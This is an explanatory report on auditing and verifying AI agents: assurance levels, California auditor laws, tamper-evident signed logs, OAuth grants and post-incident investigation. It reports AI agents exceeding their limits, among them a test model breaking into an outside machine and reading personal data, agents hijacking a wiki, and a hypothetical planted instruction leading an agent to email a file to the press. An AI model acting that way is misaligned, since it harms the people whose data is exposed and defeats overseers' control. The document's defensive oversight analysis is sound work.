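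| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and inspections at short notice by several separate teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or a flaw in long-studied cryptography | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 with large investments soon |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for all developers of the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

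Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. An auditor would expect to find most concealment only at AAL-3 and above, and Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best. The audits available when they wrote therefore all relied on some good faith from the company.

The scale is meant for developers but is easy to apply to an operator. At Zhao's firm, an AAL-1-style auditor would read the policy on grants, interview the identity team, watch the agent ask for confirmation in its chat window, and report that nothing suggested a problem. An AAL-2-style auditor would compare the policy with the settings and would probably notice that the agent could write to any address in the world. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 audits to catch this kind of gap between policy and practice, at least in the areas the auditor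 examines. The firm would not pay $1 million for such an audit, but auditing one document agent is a much smaller job than auditing a company that trains models. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a downstream firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from an accurate examination. One cause is what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift, in which the model stays the same but somebody enables a new tool or relaxes a filter. They want each audit conclusion to list its assumptions and lapse when one fails, with software monitoring the settings that change fastest. If Zhao's firm gives its agent a payment tool on 1 April, a client can learn very little from an opinion covering March about the agent that now handles their papers. With yearly audits, the client could remain uninformed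 for months.

### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates who may conduct certain AI audits and how. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text of the first law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. As in SB 813, a covered audit is only an audit of the controls needed to comply with state law. An opinion on whether a person at Zhao's firm approves its agent's emails is probably not a covered audit, so an unregistered auditor could sell it, unless a California law requires those approvals.

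To register, an auditor lists the California laws under which it conducts audits, its certifications and the standards it applies, and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The independence rules are fairly detailed:

- An auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a relationship by itself.
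- An auditor may not evaluate a control that it designed, built or ran for the client.
- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Individuals may not seek or negotiate a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law does not. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them.

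AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to give the scope, the results with supporting documentation, possible remedies for each deficiency, and an account of whether the client followed its own safety protocols. The auditor must also describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available. This may be the most useful provision for audits of agents, since an auditor who needed the mail gateway's log and did not get it would have to disclose that. However, the auditor has to give the report only to the client, and no one has to publish it or send it to the state. The client could therefore advertise that it had passed an audit without revealing that the auditor did not get the log.

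Auditors must keep their reports and the documentation supporting the results for at least ten years, while the EU requires operators to keep their own logs for at least six months. If an auditor copied Zhao's firm's March logs into its files, the copies could outlast the originals by more than nine years, held by someone with less reason than the firm to alter them. They might be more useful to a claimant than the audit opinion, though the auditor would have only the records it examined.

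Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

### A voluntary audit's weight in court

SB 813 (enacted text on CalMatters) adds a voluntary tier on top of registration. When designating auditors, the agency must consider their technical expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. A designated auditor may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. It must report each year on its methods and on any funding changes that bear on its independence, and it can lose its designation for reasons including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor documentation.

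Neither law requires an audit, so a company's reason to hire an auditor must come from customers, insurers or the courts, and legislators weakened the legal protection that an audit would give. One early version of SB 813 gave the developer of a certified AI product a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the enacted law, the fact that an auditor performed an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a judge or jury decides how much weight to give it.

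Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's summary, tells businesses that an audit can help mitigate their liability. It can, but it can also hurt them, because the provision concerns whether an audit took place and does not limit what either side may draw from it. If an auditor had warned Zhao's firm in January that its agent could send email without a grant, the person harmed in March would want to use that warning in court.

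Removing the stronger protections weakened the incentive to hire an auditor, but it was probably right, because an auditor at AAL-1 relies heavily on the company's own statements. If such an audit had been a complete defence, a company could have defeated a claim partly by using records it had written and selected.

The software industry group BSA, the Business Software Alliance, raised another objection to SB 813. It argued that the bill could move California away from international standards on AI assurance, even though companies build and sell AI across borders. BSA welcomed the instruction that the agency consider existing national and international standards. The enacted law also directs the agency, where practicable, to accept audits that companies commissioned to meet substantially similar requirements elsewhere. On paper, this addresses much of the objection, but how well it does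 so in practice will depend on the agency's criteria. Virginia has been more cautious than California and has passed a law to study the matter.

### The deadlines and the November recommendations

Published summaries disagree on when these rules begin, mainly because the governor changed some of the dates nine days after signing the laws. The statutes give the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designated auditors and until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), which appeared before the governor signed the laws, gives the 2028 date. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, requires the agency to publish the criteria by 1 May 2027 and open the registry by 1 December 2027.

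The order brings the criteria forward by eight months and the registry by thirteen, though Mondaq's summary describes the change as "about a year". The order does not mention the ban on unregistered audits, so the ban still starts on 1 January 2029. Registration will therefore be voluntary for about thirteen months.

The order also called for recommendations on stronger rules by 16 November 2026. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, dates the resulting document to that day. The governor's office announced it two days later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for AI companies, and developers would have to undergo independent testing through training, development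 and deployment. State officials could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

UA.News adds that licensed verification organisations would have to give regulators unredacted findings, which would fix a weakness in AB 1405, under which only the client receives the report. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts, and it can take up new bills from 7 December. Because the proposals are aimed at developers, a firm that only runs an agent could still decide for itself whether to hire an auditor, even if all of them became law.

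### Outside assessors at the AI companies

Some of the largest developers have let assessors in without a statute requiring it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed four companies in February and March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report*. An assessor that sees several competitors can notice when one lacks a safeguard the others have. Brundage and colleagues count this among the advantages of outside auditors over a company's own staff.

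On 14 October 2026, METR proposed a two-step assessment. The assessor first surveys the company's own record of misbehaviour by its AI systems, then tests whether that record understates the risk. This order makes sense for anyone who has to rely on the company's files. At Zhao's firm, the assessor would begin with the incidents the firm had noted, perhaps a blocked email and a complaint or two. The assessor would then look for incidents the firm had missed, for instance by planting a hidden instruction in a test document and checking whether the resulting email appeared in the firm's incident list. If it did not, the short list would be poor evidence that the agent behaved well. The assessor would still need the firm's permission to run the test.

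In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. By then its agents had breached Hugging Face and California's Attorney General had sued the company. OpenAI also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under a White House accord on AI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and internal documentation, and may question the staff responsible. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's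 own tests.

This access seems closest to AAL-2. It is probably well beyond what most evaluators had in late 2025, when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field and found that evaluators mostly saw what any customer could. But not all four engagements are assurance. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help fix them, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish its findings. Accountants would call much of that consulting. If AB 1405 applied, Goodfire could not later audit a control it had helped to build.

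OpenAI also chose the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund assessors. Money is part of the difficulty. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, The Next Web reported.

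### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has tried making audits compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

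The audit consists mostly of arithmetic. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

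In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in roughly two years. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline to raise such complaints, three-quarters of their test calls went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

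The city had relied on complaints, but a rejected candidate is unlikely to suspect that an employer skipped an audit. Employers also decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to fall under the law, so when a company has published no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law. Most of the Comptroller's findings concern enforcement and do not show that the auditors did poor work. They suggest that a legal duty to hire an auditor achieves little unless a public authority looks for companies that do not comply. California has registration rules for auditors but does not require companies to hire one, so it has not yet faced the enforcement task at which New York failed.

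### When the operator chooses the logs

A New York auditor calculates the ratios from data that the employer or the tool's vendor supplies. If the employer leaves out a batch of rejected applicants, the ratios change, and the auditor may have no way to notice. An auditor of an AI agent faces the same problem with logs.

Suppose Zhao's firm states that every email with an attachment its agent sent outside the firm in March had a valid grant, and the agent's log lists 2,000 of these emails. The auditor picks 60 at random and finds a grant for each. If 5% of the logged emails had lacked a grant, the probability of finding no exceptions in 60 would be about 4.6% (0.95 to the power of 60). The auditor can therefore conclude, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the logged emails lacked one.

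A clean sample is useful to a client who wants to know whether the firm usually follows its policy, but much less useful to the person whose information went to the press. Five per cent of 2,000 emails is 100, so a clean sample could still miss dozens of unapproved ones. If the press email was the only exception, a sample of 60 had a 3% chance of including it.

The calculation also applies only to emails in the log. If the agent never logged the press email, or somebody deleted the entry, the auditor could check all 2,000 entries and still not find it. The auditor should draw the sample from the mail gateway's log and look for a grant for each delivery, which costs little more. The value of the opinion can depend more on which list the auditor sampled than on how many items were checked, and a client who sees only a one-page certificate will probably not learn which list it was.

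The firm also holds the gateway log, and may withhold it or hand over a doctored copy. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. For the highest levels of assurance, they also propose drawing random samples of logs, comparing public documents with private ones, and protecting and rewarding employees who report concealment. An auditor of Zhao's firm could also check independently of the firm by asking the outside lawyer which emails arrived in March. That would confirm the agent's ordinary errands but not reveal an email to the press, because the auditor would not know to ask the newspaper.

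These steps make concealment harder, since the firm would have to falsify two teams' records consistently without anyone in either team objecting. But a sample is still unsuitable for testing a claim about every email, because a single exception would disprove it. To test that claim, the auditor would have to check all 2,000 emails against the grants. This would be tedious by hand, but a program could do it easily if the firm kept its grants in a form that the program could read and someone outside the firm could trust.

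## The case for technical verification

A program that checks every one of the March emails is fast, and anyone with the records and the right keys can rerun it and get the same answer. Readers of an audit opinion, by contrast, have to trust that the auditor was competent and looked at the right list. Supporters of technical verification hope to replace some of the trust people place in regulators, auditors and firms with records that nobody can secretly change.

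*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a public log for AI agents, modelled on the logs that it notes already protect billions of website certificates. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by one of many private companies. A careless or dishonest issuer could once give out a certificate for someone else's site without the owner learning of it. Public logs now record certificates under a system called Certificate Transparency, so owners can look for ones they never requested. Browsers still rely on the issuers, but an issuer that misbehaves now leaves evidence in a log it does not control.

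### A log with three entries

Suppose the agent log at Zhao's firm held only these three entries for the afternoon of 6 March. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Event | Fingerprint of the entry before | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:39: the agent opens the file | none | 4c1 |
| 2 | 15:40: the chat window logs a confirmation under an employee's account | 4c1 | a97 |
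| 3 | 15:40: the agent emails the file to the press address | a97 | e05 |

This log is a hash chain. The logging software computes each fingerprint from the entry's own text and the fingerprint of the entry before it, so the last fingerprint depends on everything above it. Suppose that after the complaint a manager edits entry 2 to name an employee who has since left the firm. The fingerprint of entry 2 changes from a97 to, say, 5d2. Entry 3 still contains a97, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

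But the manager can also recompute entry 3 in a fraction of a second, which gives a new final fingerprint, 71b, and makes the forged chain as consistent as the original. A hash chain on its own can't detect tampering by somebody who controls the whole log, only by somebody who can alter one entry but not the later ones, such as an agent that finds a way to edit a single line. It also can't show that entries are missing from the end, because a log that stops at entry 2 is still a valid chain.

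The firm can add a digital signature. The logging software signs the final fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly that fingerprint. An employee without the key can then no longer pass off a rewritten chain as the firm's log, and neither can the agent, provided the firm keeps the key out of the agent's reach. The firm's management can still sign the rewritten chain's fingerprint, 71b, because the key belongs to the firm. Doing so is risky if someone else already has a signed copy of the original. If the firm sent a client the log signed at e05 in March and shows a court the log signed at 71b in June, the two signatures together prove that the firm forged the log.

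With an outside witness, detecting a rewritten log no longer depends on luck. At four o'clock on 6 March, the firm sends the fingerprint e05 to a witness it does not control, such as its insurer or a public log, which stores it with the time. This stored fingerprint is called a checkpoint. The witness sees none of the log entries, so the firm reveals nothing about its clients. When the complaint arrives on 7 March, the manager can still rewrite the log, but the new version ends in 71b, which does not match the checkpoint. Cutting off entry 3 would also be detectable, because the shortened log ends in a97.

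A checkpoint protects only what the firm logged before it. In this example the firm had twenty minutes after the email to alter the entry unnoticed, and with checkpoints at midnight it would have had more than eight hours. As Nian and colleagues point out, signing an old record cannot prove that nobody altered it beforehand. Short intervals between checkpoints matter most for incidents that the firm notices before anyone else.

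Certificate Transparency arranges its entries in a tree, which allows short proofs about single entries. Software computes a fingerprint for each entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, layer by layer, until one remains. The witness keeps this last fingerprint, called the root. To show a client that one email's entry belongs to the log, the firm supplies that entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each layer, and the client recomputes the root. For 2,000 emails this takes at most eleven fingerprints, or 352 bytes. The client sees none of the other 1,999 entries, so a firm that cannot publish its records can still prove things about them one at a time. For a log of 10,000 entries, Zhang measured a proof of 448 bytes. A similar proof shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's.

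### Attested hardware

A witness cannot detect that an entry was false when the firm wrote it. For example, the firm could run altered logging software that records a confirmation at 15:40 whether or not anyone clicked. The chain would still be intact, the signature would be valid and the checkpoint would match.

Some processors offer a defence against this. They can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or change, and sign a report containing a fingerprint of the program they loaded. This is called remote attestation. The program creates its signing key inside the sealed area, and the report includes the public half of the key, so a checker knows that only this program could have signed the entries. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, set out the checks in order:

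1. Compare the fingerprint in the processor's report with the published fingerprint of the agent's code and configuration.
2. Confirm that the report covers the key that signed the records.
3. Check the signature on each record that matters, and its place in the log under a root that the witness holds.
4. Check that each root the witness holds extends the one before.

A firm with altered logging software fails at the first step, because its program has a different fingerprint.

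Attestation identifies the program that wrote an entry, but the program can only record what reaches it. If a manager clicked the button at the employee's unlocked computer, the log would contain an authentic entry that wrongly suggested the employee had clicked it. Someone also has to read the published code and confirm that it records its inputs accurately, and everyone has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that even their highest grade cannot detect a compromised processor or attestation service.

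The protections matter even when no large firm is involved. Zhang's system, PunkGo, keeps a log on a person's own computer, where the user is both principal and operator. It stops an agent from altering the recorded history through the system's normal functions, but somebody with full control of the computer can stop the logger, change its files and rebuild the whole tree. Zhang states that preventing this would take both trusted hardware and outside checkpoints, which PunkGo does not yet have.

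### Grading the protection

Nian and colleagues grade records on a four-step integrity scale. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries undetected. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but individual entries have no cryptographic protection. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures. Ghanem and Al-Bander also use grades from 0 to 3, but base them on who would have to cheat for a false record to survive. Grade 0 is the agent's own account of what it did. Grade 1 is a log outside the agent's control, grade 2 is a signed log with outside checkpoints, and grade 3 adds attested hardware or a comparable proof of how the record was produced.

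The table applies both scales to the three-entry log, assuming that the agent cannot write to the log directly or use the signing key.

| Protection | Detects edits by the agent | Detects later edits by the operator | Detects an entry the operator made up at the start | Integrity scale of Nian and colleagues | Evidence grade of Ghanem and Al-Bander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |
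| Ordinary log kept by the operator | Yes | No | No | 0, or 1 if append-only | 1 |
| Hash chain | Yes | Only if the operator leaves later entries alone | No | 2 | 1 |
| Hash chain and signature | Yes | Only if an outsider already has a signed copy | No | 3 | 1 |
| The same, with an outside witness | Yes | Yes, from the checkpoint onwards | No | 3 | 2 |
| The same, in attested hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the hardware is sound | 3 | 3 |

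A signed log with no outside witness reaches level 3, the top of one scale, but only grade 1, the second-lowest, on Ghanem and Al-Bander's. Level 3 is a good target for an engineer protecting a firm against its own agents or an outside hacker. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades are a better guide for a complainant in a dispute with the firm, because the firm holds the signing key. A supplier who advertises "cryptographically signed audit logs" may well be describing grade 1.

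Ghanem and Al-Bander give a whole audit the evidence grade of its weakest essential record. If Zhao's firm sent checkpoints of its agent log to a witness but kept its grants in an ordinary database, the evidence about the press email would be grade 1, because that question depends on whether a grant existed. After the complaint, the firm could create a grant, date it 6 March and have its own authorization server sign it. Witnessing the grant log would prevent this, and would probably do more good than witnessing the agent log.

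They suggest a minimum of grade 2 for high-risk systems and grade 3 for safety-critical ones, but call these minimums provisional. They also grade who controls the auditor and how much technology the auditor shares with the system it audits.

### Which agent, for whom and for what

An unaltered log is of little use if its entries do not identify the agent, the person it acted for and what that person had permitted. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to record all of this with existing technology. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the text and replaced it with its own draft, which is still work in progress and is not binding.

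The authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI, Okta and Ping Identity, some of which sell identity software. They propose no new protocol. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, they saw every new proposal for agent identity reinventing things that already worked, and concluded that the field had an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap.

Under the draft, each agent has exactly one identifier, unique within its organisation's systems. Any program could copy an identifier, so the agent also holds a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential should expire quickly. The draft advises against fixed passwords for software, known as API keys, because anyone who holds one can use it without proving who they are. The language model must never see the credentials, because a sentence hidden in a document could trick it into revealing them.

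Permissions rely on OAuth, the system behind the web pages that ask whether an app may read your calendar. The employee signs in to the authorization server and approves the request, and the server gives the agent a token naming both the agent and the employee. The service that receives the token checks it before acting.

Zhao gives an example of a working grant, for an email the agent sent on 4 March. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that the employee had approved a grant for one recipient and one file. The agent's own log entry for 10:02:14 contains a reference to this grant, with the same recipient and file hash. The mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. A program can compare these entries for every email in March and list the exceptions. The press email would be one of them, since its log entry contains a chat confirmation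 and no grant. According to Kasselman and colleagues, a click in the agent's own interface does not count as authorization unless an authorization server turns it into a grant, for instance by sending the employee a request on a separate device.

Grants can be tied to exact details without a prompt for every email. Zhao's policy lets one grant list several documents for one recipient, so the employee can approve a batch once. This should reduce the careless clicking that comes with two hundred separate prompts, and a program can still check each email against the list.

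The IETF draft applies the same principle inside a service. An ordinary token may work for many transactions, so a thief who finds one in a crash report could reuse it for a larger payment. A "transaction token" covers one transaction and its details, and stops working if someone changes the amount. However, the draft's rules for audit records are looser than its rules for tokens. The seven minimum fields for a record include the agent, the user, the tool, the action requested and the decision but, as Zhao points out, not the action's arguments. A firm could therefore follow the draft and record that its agent asked to send an email and got permission, without recording the recipient. Zhao proposes adding the arguments to the minimum fields.

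### From the user to the service

An email tool may belong to another company and may call a separate service to convert the attachment. Suppose the conversion service leaks the file, and an investigator wants to trace the request it received back to the employee.

Under the draft, the employee first delegates to the agent, and the token names them both. The agent presents this token to the email tool, which must not pass it on to the conversion service, because the service could then act as the agent anywhere the token was valid. The tool trades it at the authorization server for a new token that is valid only for the conversion service. If the service uses a different company's authorization server, the first server issues a statement that the second accepts in exchange for a token of its own. Each exchange leaves an entry on a server that the agent does not run. If every server keeps its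 entries, the investigator can follow them back one step at a time.

The draft recommends that operators be able to reconstruct such a chain, but it does not address outsiders who want to do the same. An investigator for the complainant would need logs from two or three companies, perhaps only one of which is a party to the dispute.

Academic work on "authenticated delegation" has similar aims. Tobin South and colleagues argued in 2025 that others should be able to verify who authorised an agent to act, and proposed signed, machine-readable tokens that contain the limits of the delegation. Nian and colleagues, who summarise the proposal, object that it covers only the moment of authorisation. A token establishes what an agent was permitted to do, but the investigator also has to find out which component caused the leak. The agent may have held a valid token for the conversion service and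 never used it, while the email tool made the call independently. Nian and colleagues treat tracing the full chain across several agents as an open problem. This is difficult partly because different companies' software records events in different formats.

### The gap in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications with outside data and software. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Because it is so widely used, MCP would be the obvious place to carry the chain from user to service. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (IAPP, September 2026), Duraphe argues that MCP leaves a gap because it has no built-in standards for tracing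 and logging.

The project published its latest specification on 28 July 2026 and is already planning the next. The July release improved access control by letting a company use the central identity system that handles its employees' accounts to decide which agents may reach which systems. Duraphe welcomes this change. It gives a company a list of what each agent was able to do, but after an incident that list is only a starting point.

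Tracing improved less. A trace is a reference number that each program passes to the next, so that engineers can later collect all the steps of one task. The July release standardized the names of the fields that hold this number. According to the release-candidate post from Model Context Protocol, a trace can now follow a tool call from the user's application through the MCP server to whatever the server calls next. But the MCP proposal behind the change only specifies how to label a trace when a program passes one on, and does not seem to require programs to do so. If one tool drops the number, the trace is incomplete, and because the number is not signed, a tool could also replace it with another. Traces are therefore useful for finding faults but weak evidence against a company that runs part of the chain.

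Two other changes in the release removed or began phasing out features that might have helped investigators. MCP used to group an agent's requests to a server into a session with its own identifier, and now each request stands alone. This makes large services easier to run, but investigators lose a ready-made link between the calls in one task. Developers can restore the link by having the tool issue a reference that the model passes back with each call. The project also deprecated MCP's Logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year. *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide (Jaiswal, 2026), directs developers to general-purpose logging tools instead. The loss is small, since the feature mainly let servers send diagnostic messages to the agent's side and was never an audit log.

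The project's most useful change for accountability may be that each request now includes the name of the tool it calls in a header, the part of a web message that network equipment reads first. The project made this change for efficiency, but it also lets a company's gateway allow, block or count calls to the email tool without opening the message. The gateway could also keep its own record of those calls. The header does not contain the recipient or the attachment, so the gateway would have to read the whole request to check the press email against a grant.

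### What the measurements show

Nian and colleagues give two sets of figures on how far agents are from being auditable and what it would take to make them so. They built the tools behind both sets, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the results.

Nian and colleagues used a program that scans agents' source code, without running it, for known types of security weakness. They scanned six prominent open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The program reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted whatever the model gave it without checking. The researchers argue that insecure software cannot keep trustworthy records, since an attacker who controls a tool also controls what the tool reports.

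That is reasonable, but the 617 findings are warnings, not incidents, and they measure auditability only indirectly. A project could keep a good log or none at all, however many weaknesses it has. Only 134 of the findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. A later version of the program produced 680 findings on another system, the OpenClaw assistant, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide powers. The six projects may have fewer false alarms, but Nian and colleagues do not report how many of the 617 findings anyone confirmed. Several of the six are also research software, so the scan is a poor guide to the commercial agents that firms buy.

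The second set of figures is more persuasive. Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools, intercepts each call before it runs. It extracts the text in the call's arguments, checks it for signs of risk, applies the firm's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record, which puts it at level 3 of the integrity scale. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. The model typically takes one to thirty seconds per step. An agent that made a thousand calls would lose about eight seconds in total, excluding time spent waiting for people to approve held calls.

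Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set its developers built, and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These false alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. At the same rate, Aegis would stop about 24 of the 2,000 legitimate emails from Zhao's firm in March, and someone would have to deal with each one. Blocking 48 known attacks is also weak evidence that Aegis would stop new ones written by attackers who have studied its rules.

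Aegis recorded which component made each call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. Its measured delay does not include an outside witness or attested hardware. A witness should add almost no delay, because the firm can send it a checkpoint once an hour in the background. Attested hardware is a bigger commitment, because the firm has to run its agent on particular machines and publish a new fingerprint whenever it changes the code.

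In Zhang's results, PunkGo was also fast, taking less than 1.3 milliseconds for a typical action and handling about 400 actions a second. It does a different job, on one computer, so the two systems' figures are not directly comparable. Still, neither result gives much support to the claim that this kind of record-keeping is too slow for everyday agents.

Privacy is a more serious objection than speed. A witnessed log exposes any change to its entries, including an erasure made because a client has invoked a right to deletion. Nian and colleagues recognise this conflict with data protection law but do not resolve it. They mention storing fingerprints in the log in place of personal details, so that the firm could delete the details separately, but they have not tested whether enough evidence would remain for an audit.

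### What a passed check proves

For the email of 4 March, a program can prove that a signed-in employee's account approved the recipient and the file before the agent sent it, but not that the file was fit to send. Nian and colleagues limit their method to rules that software can apply mechanically, such as "this tool needs prior approval". They leave open how a program could test a rule like "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer", because the answer depends on what the file means and what the recipient already knows. Many of the rules that matter most to clients are like this.

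A passed check doesn't decide who is responsible. If an employee approves the wrong file because the agent described it wrongly, the permission is still valid and the records still agree with each other. The employee, the firm and the developer could each be at fault, and the signatures don't help divide the blame. A log can also pass every check even if an event was never recorded.

Operators also have to install all this, and few do. Only two of the earlier tools and proposals that *Auditable Agents* surveys protect their records against tampering. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents, and in all of them only the software running the agent wrote its record. The EU's logging rules do not require tamper-proofing. The IETF draft does, but it is not binding. Firms with more to hide also have less reason to send an outsider a fingerprint of their logs every hour.

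Other companies can apply some pressure, because under OAuth the service that receives a request decides whether to accept it. A bank could refuse any payment from an agent without a token for that exact amount and payee, and firms that wanted their agents to make payments would have to issue them. The bank would then hold its own copy of the evidence. This works where the recipient has a reason to be careful. A newspaper's mail server accepts email from almost anyone, so in Zhao's example only the firm's own gateway could have demanded a grant before the file went out.

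## The case for audit after an incident

Once the file in Zhao's example has reached the press, no check can retrieve it, but the firm, its client and perhaps a court will still want to know why the agent sent it. Supporters of post-hoc audit think people learn the most at this point, because rules, audit opinions and signature checks look for anticipated problems, and some failures come from problems nobody anticipated. An investigator with the full record of such a failure can also work out who was responsible.

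### What an investigator can learn from a failure

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model had broken into another organisation's computer in January, during a test of its hacking skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* gives the company's account. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, determined that the task had become impossible and tried to abort it, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the testing software. The model tried to stop seven more times, then explored further and reached an outside machine that it took to be part of the exercise. There it gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

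A log that began with the break-in would have shown little besides an attack. From the whole transcript, an investigator can also see that the agent tried to stop eight times and was mistaken about whose machine it had broken into, and can assign much of the responsibility to the people who set up the test. The agent's inability to quit is easy to fix once somebody knows about it, but a checker who had never seen it happen might not have thought to test for it.

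Someone investigating the press email could start by finding where the press address first appears in the agent's transcript. If it came from a document in the folder rather than from the employee, somebody may have planted an instruction in that document.

The investigator could then test for a planted instruction by running the agent again. One rerun would prove little, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the agent emails the press in 30 of 50 runs on the original folder, and in none of 50 runs after the investigator deletes the suspicious sentence. The sentence is then almost certainly the cause. The firm cannot fairly blame the employee, and would have to explain why an agent that reads other people's documents could write to any address. But the experiment needs the same model and settings that the firm used on 6 March. If the vendor has since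 withdrawn the model, the investigator has only the transcript.

Audit after an incident is also cheaper, since the firm pays to examine one email closely instead of all 2,000. But it can't begin until somebody notices a problem. Anthropic missed the January break-in when it first searched 141,006 test sessions for such cases. It found the overlooked sessions in August, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. By then, a company that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum in the EU's AI Act, could have deleted the evidence. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

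Outsiders may learn of an incident later still, or never. In September a research group reported that agents had taken over a little-known German wiki as a message board and posted about 18,000 times. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the incident before Reuters made it public. The company responded that AI developers do not yet have a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that does not look like an ordinary security breach.

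### The questions and the access METR wants

METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. Companies would have plenty to investigate, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

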